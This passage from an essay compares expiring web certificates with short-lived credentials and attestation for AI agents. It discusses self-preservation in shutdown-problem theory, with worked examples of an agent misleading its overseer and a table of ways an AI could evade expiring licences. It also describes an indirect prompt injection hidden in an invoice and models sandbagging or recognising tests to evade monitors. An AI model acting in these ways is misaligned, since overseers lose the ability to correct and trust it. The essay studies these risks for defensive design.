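If the issuer's answer didn't arrive, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway. Engineers call this a soft fail, or failing open. It let legitimate pages load when the issuer couldn't be reached. For example, a traveller at an airport may have to pay on a web page before the Wi-Fi lets her reach anything else, including the issuer, so a strict browser would refuse to show her the payment page. But a thief with a bank's key usually has to get between the victim and the bank to use it, for instance by running a café's wireless network. From there he can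 also block the browser's request to the issuer, so the check tended to fail during the attacks it was meant to stop.

Google instead gave its Chrome browser a short built-in list of revoked certificates. Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 0.35% of all revocations. Google had left out many on purpose, including some that owners had made for purely administrative reasons, so this figure makes the list look worse than it was. But even for the 1,000 most visited sites, the list contained only 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

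Revocation protects a visitor only if the site's owner revokes the certificate and the visitor's browser checks for revocation. If 13% of owners have revoked after a month and half of their visitors' browsers check, revocation protects about 6.5% of visitors. The one-half figure is a guess, and it is too high for phones.

The figures are more than ten years old, and browsers have changed since, but Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, still calls revocation "an unreliable system" in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reports that a database fault temporarily left recently revoked certificates off its published lists.

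### Certificates that last four days

*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) had already proposed relying on expiry instead. A site would still buy a year's service from its issuer, but it would receive a web address for downloading certificates that each lasted four days. A program on the site's server would run daily and fetch a new certificate before the old one expired. To revoke a site's certificate, the issuer would stop supplying new ones.

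Short-lived certificates had the advantage that browsers already refused expired ones. Browsers needed only a clock to do this, so an attacker on the café's network had no revocation check to block. The four-day lifetime matched the average time that browsers stored an issuer's answer about revocation, so an owner who reported a stolen key would wait no longer for browsers to reject the certificate than under the existing system.

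A single failed download wouldn't take the site down, because the previous certificate would still have a few days left. Suppose each daily attempt has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the site goes down after three failures in a row. If the failures were independent, the chance of any three consecutive attempts all failing would be about one in a billion. The real risk is higher, because a broken script or a long outage at the issuer would make all three fail.

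Topalovic and colleagues built a prototype that let Apache, a common web server, load new certificates without dropping existing connections. This shows that the scheme can work on a server, but not how many sites would go offline if everyone used it.

The program on the server checks that the new certificate contains the same public key as the old one, so if a thief has copied the matching private key unnoticed, each new certificate works for the thief too. The thief can download it by visiting the site. Four-day certificates therefore stop the thief within days only if the owner discovers the theft or the site changes its key at every renewal.

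Expiry doesn't always block a connection either. The browser shows a full-page warning, but Topalovic and colleagues note that people may click through it. They recommend that browsers refuse expired certificates outright, as some sites already required.

### From five years to 47 days

The maximum life of a web certificate is set to fall sharply. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, writes the rules. Its first version allowed 60 months. In April 2025 its members approved a cut from 398 days to 47, in stages that Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out:

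| Date of issue | Longest permitted life | Mean exposure if renewal always ends the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

(The last column is half the term, as in the earlier formula with q = 0.) The schedule was still in place in July 2026, at the time of a later CA/Browser Forum (2026) proposal to remove an outdated reference to 398 days from a related document.

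CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives two main reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. First, a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued, and that description becomes less likely to be accurate over time. A company may sell its domain name, for example, and still hold a working certificate for it. Second, the ballot calls relying on revocation alone "untenable" but describes validity periods, and their enforcement by relying parties, as "incredibly reliable."

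All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 issuers. Five issuers abstained and none voted against. One of the five, the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, warned that some sites without automatic renewal might give up encryption. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes its statement and explains that browsers show only a subtle warning for an unencrypted site. A site with an expired certificate gets the full-page warning, so a careless owner's site could look safer with no certificate at all. Sydney's train drivers had a similar reason to jam the pedal with a flag.

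Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes ahead of the timetable. It has issued 90-day certificates since 2015, and these were still the vast majority in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028, according to its October post *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

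Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to all its users since January 2026. They last 160 hours, and site owners have to opt in. McPherrin wrote at the launch that there was no plan to make them the default, and the October post still lists them only as an option. They are the closest thing on the public web to what Topalovic and colleagues proposed. Ristić explains in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that certificates this short-lived don't include revocation information, so browsers depend on the expiry date.

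### Two outages from a date

On 6 December 2018, millions of smartphone users in Britain, Japan and other countries lost mobile internet access, including customers of O2, Britain's second-biggest network, and Japan's SoftBank, according to CDRinfo's *Software Issue Casued Networking Outages in Ericsson Systems* (2018). Tech Monitor (2018) reported that O2's customers had no network for nearly 24 hours and that the fault affected companies in an estimated 11 countries.

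Both networks used Ericsson equipment. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the trouble to two versions of the software for one part of the core network. The full statement, in TelecomTV's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), identifies an expired certificate in that software as the main issue, though Ericsson had not finished its analysis.

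This was a false suspension on a national scale. No one had stolen a key, and the same equipment had carried the same traffic the day before. The damage was widespread because many networks had the same certificate. If each had received its own, with a different expiry date, the first failure would have affected only one network, and the other operators would have had warning.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a similar outage five months later. Mozilla signs add-ons, small extra programs such as ad blockers, so that Firefox can refuse malicious ones. Nearly all add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which links the signature on each add-on to an authority that Firefox trusts. The certificate expired just after 6 p.m. Pacific time on 3 May 2019, and almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of users, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre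 and Miller, 2019).

BTW Media puts the first repair at 2:44 a.m., less than nine hours later. Firefox checked add-ons only about once a day. If those checks were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 36% of browsers would have checked before the repair went out. The long gap between checks gave Mozilla time to reach some users before anything broke, though it is normally a weakness because a bad add-on can keep running until the next check.

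Mozilla sent the repair through a channel it normally used for experiments, and some people had to turn on data reporting to receive it. Mozilla later said it was deleting the data it had collected from them. The permanent fix came in a new version of Firefox, and people with older versions had to install a separate add-on. A system designed to stop by default also needs a way to restart that still works while everything is stopped.

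Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement, which it planned to install. But staff believed that Firefox ignored the expiry date on this kind of certificate, partly because Mozilla had turned off a related check after an earlier incident. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that nobody had tested how the browser would behave on future dates. Setting a test computer's clock forward a month would probably have revealed the problem. The unexpected outage was the opposite of the failure on the Waterfall railway, where engineers relied on a stop that didn't happen.

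### Equifax: a lapse that nobody noticed

An expired certificate can also switch off a safeguard. In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit files. They took personal data on more than 145 million people. Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic for signs of such attacks. Most of the traffic was encrypted, and the device needed a valid certificate to read it. The certificate had expired, so the device let that traffic through uninspected.

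Official reports disagree about how long this went on. *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, says the device had been inactive for 19 months. *Data Protection* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. The second figure stops when the attack began in mid-May 2017, but Equifax did not replace the certificate until the end of July. Counting to that later date adds two and a half months to the second figure and leaves a gap of about six months between the reports.

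Equifax staff noticed suspicious traffic almost as soon as they installed the new certificate. A working device would have given them a chance to catch the attackers during the roughly 76 days the attackers spent in Equifax's systems, though it might not have stopped them on the first day. The expired certificate didn't let the attackers in.

Equifax's lapse differed from O2's mainly in how the device failed. O2's customers complained at once, so the fault lasted a day. Equifax's website kept working, and the fault lasted at least a year. If the device had blocked traffic it couldn't read, the dispute website would have gone down the day the certificate expired, and somebody would probably have renewed it that week. The outage would have been a nuisance, but far less damaging than the breach. The House committee's staff also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including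 79 for monitoring important domains. With so many lapses and so few visible effects, Equifax's employees had little to tell them which ones mattered.

### What automatic renewal proves

Having software renew certificates is the obvious remedy for forgotten expiry dates. On the web, most such software uses a standard called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment). A program on the site's server asks the issuer for a certificate for, say, example.com. The issuer chooses some data and sends it to the program, which places it at an address within example.com. The issuer then checks that address and, if it finds the data, signs a certificate without anyone having to approve it. In *Long Live Short-Lived Certificates!*, Hancock (2025) counted 29 million certificates maintained by Certbot, a popular ACME program that she manages.

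Automation should prevent most outages caused by forgotten expiry dates. The CA/Browser Forum's ballot says that it "certainly helps" but isn't a panacea, and gives no figures for outages before and after automation. Renewal scripts can also assume an old certificate lifetime, so Let's Encrypt warns site owners to look for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83 in theirs. A script that renews on day 80 works with a 90-day certificate, but a 64-day certificate would have expired 16 days before the script tried to renew it.

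A newer extension, ACME Renewal Information, lets the issuer tell the program when to renew. Let's Encrypt (2026) describes the organisation's annual rehearsal for a mass revocation, which Mozilla requires. The "affected" test sites receive a message to renew immediately. This combines an order with an expiry date, and the site stays online if its program responds.

Automatic renewal also makes every site depend on the issuer. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt found an error in some of its own certificates and stopped issuing new ones. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History* shows a gap of 2 hours and 26 minutes. Few sites that renewed on schedule should have noticed, because Let's Encrypt advises renewing after about two-thirds of a certificate's life, which leaves 21 days to spare on a 64-day certificate and 53 hours on a six-day one. The same rule would leave 100 seconds on a five-minute agent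 token, so a similar pause would have stopped every agent that depended on the issuer.

The ACME check proves that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain name at that moment. A former owner fails the check because they can no longer place data on the domain. Ma, in *Short-lived Certificates Reduce the Risk of Website Impersonation*, describes how former owners' old certificates often keep working, and early expiry limits how long they can. The check does not detect bad conduct. A shop that takes money and ships nothing passes every time because it controls its own domain. An intruder who has taken over the shop's server also passes, because the renewal program there still completes the check.

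Let's Encrypt is also making this check more frequent. It can currently reuse one proof of control for 30 days, but the limit falls to ten days in February 2027 and to seven hours in 2028. The proof will be more recent, but it will still show only control of the domain.

### From websites to AI agents

The web provides good evidence that expiry helps protect against stolen or outdated credentials. The freight company could expect the same benefit if a thief copied its agent's token.

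That depends on the bank, however. Expiry works on the web because a few browser makers enforce it for everybody, and a site that ignores the rules loses its visitors. AI agents deal with thousands of services, and each decides for itself what to check and when. In the Cequence survey described earlier, only about a third of organisations checked an agent's authority when it took a specific action. The web's record is weak evidence about a market in which many services don't check for expired certificates, because nearly every relying party on the web refuses them.

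The record also offers little evidence about very short terms. A six-day certificate lasts 1,920 times as long as a five-minute token, and most sites still use longer ones. Site owners can often fix a failed renewal the next day. Nobody would have that much time to fix one for an agent with a five-minute token, so any estimate of false suspensions based on websites would probably be too low for agents.

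The well-known outages don't show how often certificates lapse by accident. The O2 and Firefox outages became famous because they affected millions of people, while most lapses affect one small site for a few hours. To estimate the rate, researchers could compare repeated scans and count the sites that kept showing a certificate after its expiry date. They would also need to contact the owners, because some of those sites were probably abandoned.

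Shorter certificate lifetimes also shift renewal from people to software. Let's Encrypt says it chose 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. A site owner could renew a 47-day certificate by hand about eight times a year, but few would renew one every six days. Websites lose little when renewal is automated, because the person who renewed the certificate wasn't judging the site's behaviour. Automating renewal for an AI agent, however, might remove the only person who looked at what the agent was doing.

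An ordinary website also has no plans, and it does nothing to influence its next renewal except place the data where the issuer asks. Liu and colleagues couldn't have measured how often an issuer would catch a misbehaving holder, even with five million certificates, because issuers were checking whether the holder controlled a name.

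## What can be checked about an AI at each renewal?

The issuer of an AI agent's credential could check at least four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Method | What a pass proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder still has the key | The agent signs a fresh random number | Something that can use the key is asking | Who or what is using it, and why |
| The agent runs on the expected machine | A chip in the server signs the number with its own key | A particular server answered | Which software the server is running |
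| The software and weights are unchanged | The hardware signs fingerprints of what it loaded | The build is the one the issuer approved | Whether that build was any good, and what it has read since |
| Its behaviour is still acceptable | Somebody tests the agent or reviews its work | It behaved well in the cases examined | Every other case |

The first two checks take well under a second, so they fit into a five-minute term, but a thorough test of behaviour can take days.

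Many agents would fail even the first check because they use static API keys (fixed passwords for programs), and NIST points out that these keys don't prove identity. Adding the machine check makes a stolen agent key much less useful on other machines. But a thief could forward the issuer's random number to the real server and pass back the answer, unless that answer also identifies the agent's key. An intruder already on the real server passes both checks.

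### From a fingerprint to a signed report

The third check is attestation, which relies on a hash, a number calculated from a file that serves as its fingerprint. The usual formula, SHA-256, gives a 256-bit number whatever the file's size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

If the freight company ran its agent and model on its own server, attestation would work like this:

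1. When the company approves the agent, it calculates hashes of the harness, the tools, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any task). It gives the list to the issuer.
2. When the server starts, fixed code in the hardware hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the agent. The hardware stores the results where later programs can't overwrite them.
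3. At renewal, the issuer sends a nonce, as in Petrie's chip licences.
4. The hardware puts the nonce, the hashes and the agent's public key into a report, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The issuer checks that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the hashes match its list. If they do, it signs a new credential for the agent's public key.

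*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an IETF architecture that lets one party judge the report and another rely on it. The bank could then accept a specialist's verdict without knowing every approved hash.

The company can also run the agent in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read or change. Without this protection, an intruder might alter the agent in memory after the server had hashed it, and the hashes would still match. Phones use these environments to protect keys and biometric data, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

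Matching hashes show that the agent's build is the same one the company approved, but they don't show that it is safe. If the agent had a serious flaw when the company approved it, its hashes will still match at every renewal.

### Attestation on AI chips

Most work on attestation has dealt with ordinary processors, but an agent's model normally runs on a GPU or another AI accelerator. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that attests both. The user sends a nonce and receives a report on the server's protected area and a separate signed report from the GPU, which establishes the chip's identity. Other measurements cover the agent's code, the model and any LoRAs, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task.

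At an assumed two gigabytes a second, hashing a terabyte of model weights would take more than eight minutes, longer than a five-minute token lasts. Omega saves time by measuring only the components that are new since the last measurement. At present the main processor checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, and somebody could change them in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking the model on the same GPU that runs it.

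The IETF's attestation standards are only partly finished. It published the architecture in January 2023 and a token format in 2025. Two documents on how to express attestation results were drafts in May 2026, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

Some published designs are also far from working hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt before each run, and blocks the run if anything differs. But it is a simulation in which no hardware signs anything, and it doesn't measure the underlying machine. If a request later reaches an agent in another organisation, the system doesn't check that agent again.

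The main weakness of attestation is the signing key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts it can sign reports claiming that the chip is running software it isn't. Researchers have extracted such keys from ordinary processors more than once, sometimes with physical access to the machine and sometimes through flaws that the manufacturer later patched. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an open problem for AI hardware, especially if the attacker could be a state. The risk is greater when the evidence is for someone other than the chip's owner. The freight company has little reason to attack its own server, but an owner who wants to deceive a regulator has a motive to extract the key and physical access to the chip.

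All three identity checks also depend on signatures that nobody can forge. If attackers could forge those an issuer accepts, neither a key nor an attestation report would prove anything. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that, in early December 2026, US agencies and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand quantum computers), though he was still waiting for the situation to become clearer.

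Most companies can't measure their model's weights at all, because they rent the model. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November 2026 are available only through the companies' online services, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The freight company could attest its own harness but would have to trust the provider about the model. Providers may also send selected users' requests to an updated model to compare it with the current one, sometimes after asking them to opt in, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. (CERRE is a think tank on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

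### When is it still the same AI?

Before an issuer can check that an agent is unchanged, it has to decide what counts as the agent, and the weights alone aren't enough. As thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An issuer that checked only a hash of the weights couldn't tell them apart.

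Checking an AI's weights wouldn't distinguish between copies of it. If a freight company runs twenty copies of its agent and one picks up false information in its memory, all twenty still have the same weights. The company could suspend only the affected copy, but the other nineteen may be just as easy to mislead. Suspending the model would stop all twenty, including those doing good work.

CERRE sorts the changes that could alter an AI system's risks into four layers: the model, the surrounding system (such as its tools and prompts), the safeguards, and the people responsible for it. In one of its examples, the HR department of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A hash that leaves out the settings would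 not detect this change.

Hashing everything would wrongly suspend an agent at every renewal, because its memory changes as it works and its hash would stop matching the approved one after the first task. The issuer has to decide which parts must stay the same and which may change. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* requires the model, tools and system prompt to stay the same. This is a reasonable choice, but the parts that may change include whatever the agent has read and remembered.

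An agent can also perform worse when nobody has changed any part of it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it with data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward system now receives scores that mean something slightly different and may miss patients who are getting worse, even though every hash of the ward system would still match.

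### An invoice with an instruction in it

At 11:02 on Tuesday, the freight agent opens a $4,800 invoice from a haulier on its approved list. A thief who has broken into the haulier's email has added a line, in white text on a white background, stating that the haulier has changed banks and that this invoice and all future ones should be paid into a new account. The model follows the instruction. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model through a document rather than from its user.

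At each renewal, the issuer can check that the agent signs a random number with the right key, on the right server, and that the hashes of its harness, tools, system prompt and weights match the expected values. An agent could pass all these checks, have its token renewed for five minutes, and still pay a thief a minute later.

Nothing the issuer measured had changed. A reader commenting on NIST's post described a similar gap: "The agent changes tools mid-run. The key is still the same." In the payment example, even the tools stayed the same. The bank could stop the payment if the token listed approved account numbers, but not if it listed only hauliers' names. If the agent stored the new account in its memory, it will probably pay next week's invoice to the thief too.

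Recent models resist most such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections resisted in automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but a thief could send 330 invoices automatically. The real number could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's attacks come from a program trained to find weaknesses, and a thief may be less skilled or may know a trick that the program doesn't use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test in the card.

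Checking the agent's actions is more likely to catch the payment. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether the observed actions of an AI agent on a supercomputer fit limits derived from its authorised job. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. Such a check would miss the $4,800 payment if the limit were "pay only approved hauliers", but would catch it if the limit were "pay only accounts that somebody has confirmed by phone".

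### Testing behaviour again

The issuer could also test the agent before each renewal. By the same arithmetic as for the train pedal, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the freight agent goes wrong in fewer than one task in 10,000. If each test took two minutes and cost 50 cents (both invented figures), the full set would take 1,000 hours of agent time and cost $15,000. A thousand copies working in parallel could finish in an hour, so the company could run the tests before a daily renewal, for about $5.5 million a year, but not before a renewal every five minutes.

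A less demanding plan would be to run 100 new tests a day. The table uses the earlier exposure formula with a 24-hour term, on the assumption that the issuer refuses renewal after one failed test.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 100 tests miss it (q) | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 37% | 26 hours |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 99% | about 100 days |

Daily testing therefore works well for common faults and badly for rare ones.

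Tests that involve people take longer. In one exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, experts had up to 16 hours, the length of 192 five-minute certificate terms, to complete research tasks with the model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they couldn't have finished in that time without it. The exercise measured the model's abilities, which an issuer may need to know about before renewing a certificate.

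The practical approach is probably to test each build thoroughly once, then use attestation at every short renewal to confirm that the same build is still running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* mentions research that would support this, in which trusted hardware produces an unforgeable record of a particular model's safety test scores. The test results apply only to the parts that the hashes cover, so somebody still has to look at the agent's memory and recent work.

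A new build needs new tests even if it is generally better. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

Repeating exactly the same tests would make it easier to see whether an agent had changed, but tests can become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models did so well on them that the results were no longer useful. It also warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards directly, because the test data and grading change over time.

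### Models that recognise a test

Test results are less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it does in normal use. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication to explain this limitation more fully. The revised card states that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. It also describes "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

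In some tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Because it was acting under instruction, these results show its abilities rather than its tendencies. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but an issuer relying on those results has to assume that the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

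Test awareness is getting worse. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the model's card as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. That is possible, but one comparison is limited evidence for it.

There is some evidence on how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, then repeated its behavioural tests. Some bad behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other results hardly changed. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking for a test may be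 one of the ways it detects misuse, in which case it would also make that check in real use. The effect was modest, but it was measured in only one model, and OpenAI's findings concern newer ones.

If the freight agent recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, the company would learn only as much from 30,000 clean tests as from 3,000 that the agent didn't recognise. The company could then rule out a fault that occurs in one task in 1,000, but not one that occurs in one in 10,000. Running more tests wouldn't help if the agent recognised all of them.

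Checking real work avoids much of this problem. The duty engineer could pick ten of last week's payments at random and phone the hauliers, and the agent could not have known which ten she would choose. OpenAI checks more broadly, using software to monitor all of Astra's tool use when it works for outside customers, "with significant compute cost". When OpenAI uses Astra internally, the monitoring can also page a person who can stop the work.

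### Certificates that last for years

European law already has expiring certificates for some AI systems, with much longer terms. Under the EU AI Act, an independent assessor called a notified body can certify that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and four years for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics. The provider can apply for an extension, which requires a re-assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements before the certificate expires, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

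Most systems under Annex III will never have such a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems without a notified body in seven of the annex's eight areas, including employment and education. A system that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk and have no certificate to expire. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider that follows the official standards can also choose self-assessment.

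Nobody yet knows how well renewal will work. The European Union has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products, but left Article 44 unchanged. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and Kuch question whether several of the assessment procedures suit AI, since the Act borrows many of them from laws on other products.

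AI models change much faster than the certificates expire. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. At that pace, nineteen successors would be released before a four-year certificate expired. The certificate might also outlast the model it was issued for, because Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2 is a year after its release, according to TecAdmin.

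The Act also requires a new assessment, regardless of the date, after a "substantial modification", because it treats the result as a new AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that could count. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count.

It is less clear whether a new underlying model requires a new certificate. In another CERRE variant of the hiring example, the vendor replaces the model with a newer version that makes noticeably different predictions. CERRE's answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update, which gives providers a reason to write that assessment broadly. A provider who succeeded could replace the model every few months under the same four-year certificate, while one with a narrow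 assessment might need a new certificate each time.

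## Can an AI keep itself authorised?

Renewal checks are less trustworthy if the AI has a reason to want a particular result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that almost any AI with a fixed goal has such a reason. In a passage of his book *Human Compatible* that Conitzer quotes, a machine has the job of fetching coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it understands that it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so disabling the off-switch becomes part of the job. The machine doesn't need to fear death to have this reason to stay on, and a machine that calculated the digits of pi would have it too.

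Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument covers only one goal at a time. An agent that wants to fetch the coffee may also want to respect people's wishes, and staying on could help with the first goal but conflict with the second. This is a fair reason not to treat resistance as certain. But the agent still has a reason to stay on, and whether the second goal outweighs it depends on training that nobody fully understands.

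### The trouble with paying an AI to stop

An obvious remedy is to reward the AI for shutting down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows why the size of the reward matters so much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the freight agent scores 100 points for a week's bookings if nobody presses its shutdown button, and c points for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50%. The agent could cut that to 10% by misleading the duty engineer, but it would lose five points' worth of bookings by doing so.

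- If it leaves her alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c.
- If it misleads her, it expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × c.

With c at 20, misleading the engineer is worth 87.5 points to the agent and leaving her alone only 60. Honesty is the better choice only when c is above 88.75. But if c is above 101.25, the agent does better with a different trick, giving up five points to raise the chance of a press to 90%. It might do this by causing harm, so that the engineer feels she has to stop it. The safe range narrows as the tricks use up fewer points, and if they use none, only a reward of exactly 100 is safe.

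At exactly 100, the agent is indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to attack it, but also no reason to report a broken wire. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to build other agents only if those agents obeyed shutdown commands. None of their proposals met all their requirements.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) extended the result to a wider class of agents. He proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to make that happen. A second theorem suggests that agents discerning enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The third theorem is that patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and that the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice.

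Thorstad disputes one of the conditions, that the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the consequences. His dog would rather eat something horrible than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working and still stop on request, because it takes the request as a sign that something may be wrong or because it cares about obeying. Thornley's theorems don't rule out such an agent, but they show what its designers have to achieve, and a dog's obedience is only limited evidence that they can achieve it.

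### When an AI has a reason to keep its switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that would have an incentive to keep its off-switch. The AI tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, giving the human a chance to stop it.

Suppose the freight agent estimates a 70% chance that a large payment would benefit the company by ten points and a 30% chance that it would harm the company by ten. Paying at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the agent waits and the engineer always decides correctly, only a good payment goes through, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. The agent does better by leaving the switch alone because the engineer has information that it lacks.

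If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the agent should wait only if she is wrong less than 30% of the time. If it were 99% sure of the payment, she would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also found that when humans have limited rationality, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either side more information could make the AI wait more or less, so better information isn't a dependable remedy.

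If the engineer approves everything, waiting for her is worth four points, the same as not waiting. The agent then gains nothing from her oversight and would skip it if it caused any delay.

The result also depends on the agent wanting what is best for the company. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

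### What a default stop changes

An AI agent can keep itself running by blocking a kill switch's shutdown order. If it instead needs a licence that its overseers must regularly renew, cutting off contact with them means it stops when the licence expires.

| What the AI does | With a kill switch | With an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the line to its overseers | Keeps running | Stops at the end of the term |
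| Hides its misconduct | Keeps running, because nobody orders a stop | Keeps running, because somebody renews it |
| Obtains the renewal key | No such key exists | Can renew itself indefinitely |
| Runs a copy outside the scheme | The copy keeps running | The copy keeps running |

The default stop is a clear improvement in the first row but creates a new target in the third. Thornley's first theorem still applies, because an agent that prefers another term will do whatever makes renewal more likely. The designer hopes that good conduct will be the easiest way to get renewed.

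Whether an agent benefits more from honesty depends on how well the checks detect dishonesty. Suppose an honest agent has a 99.9% chance of each renewal and any refusal is final. It will run for 1,000 terms on average. A dishonest agent with a 90% chance will run for ten on average, so it benefits more overall only if it gains more than 100 times as much per term. If its chance is 99%, the threshold falls to ten times as much. If both agents have the same chance of renewal, any extra gain per term makes dishonesty worthwhile.

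The calculation assumes a patient agent. Patience made Thornley's agents harder to shut down, but here it gives the agent a reason to behave well for a long time. However, the agent may also be waiting for one opportunity worth more than all its future terms. Soares and colleagues mention this risk, called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

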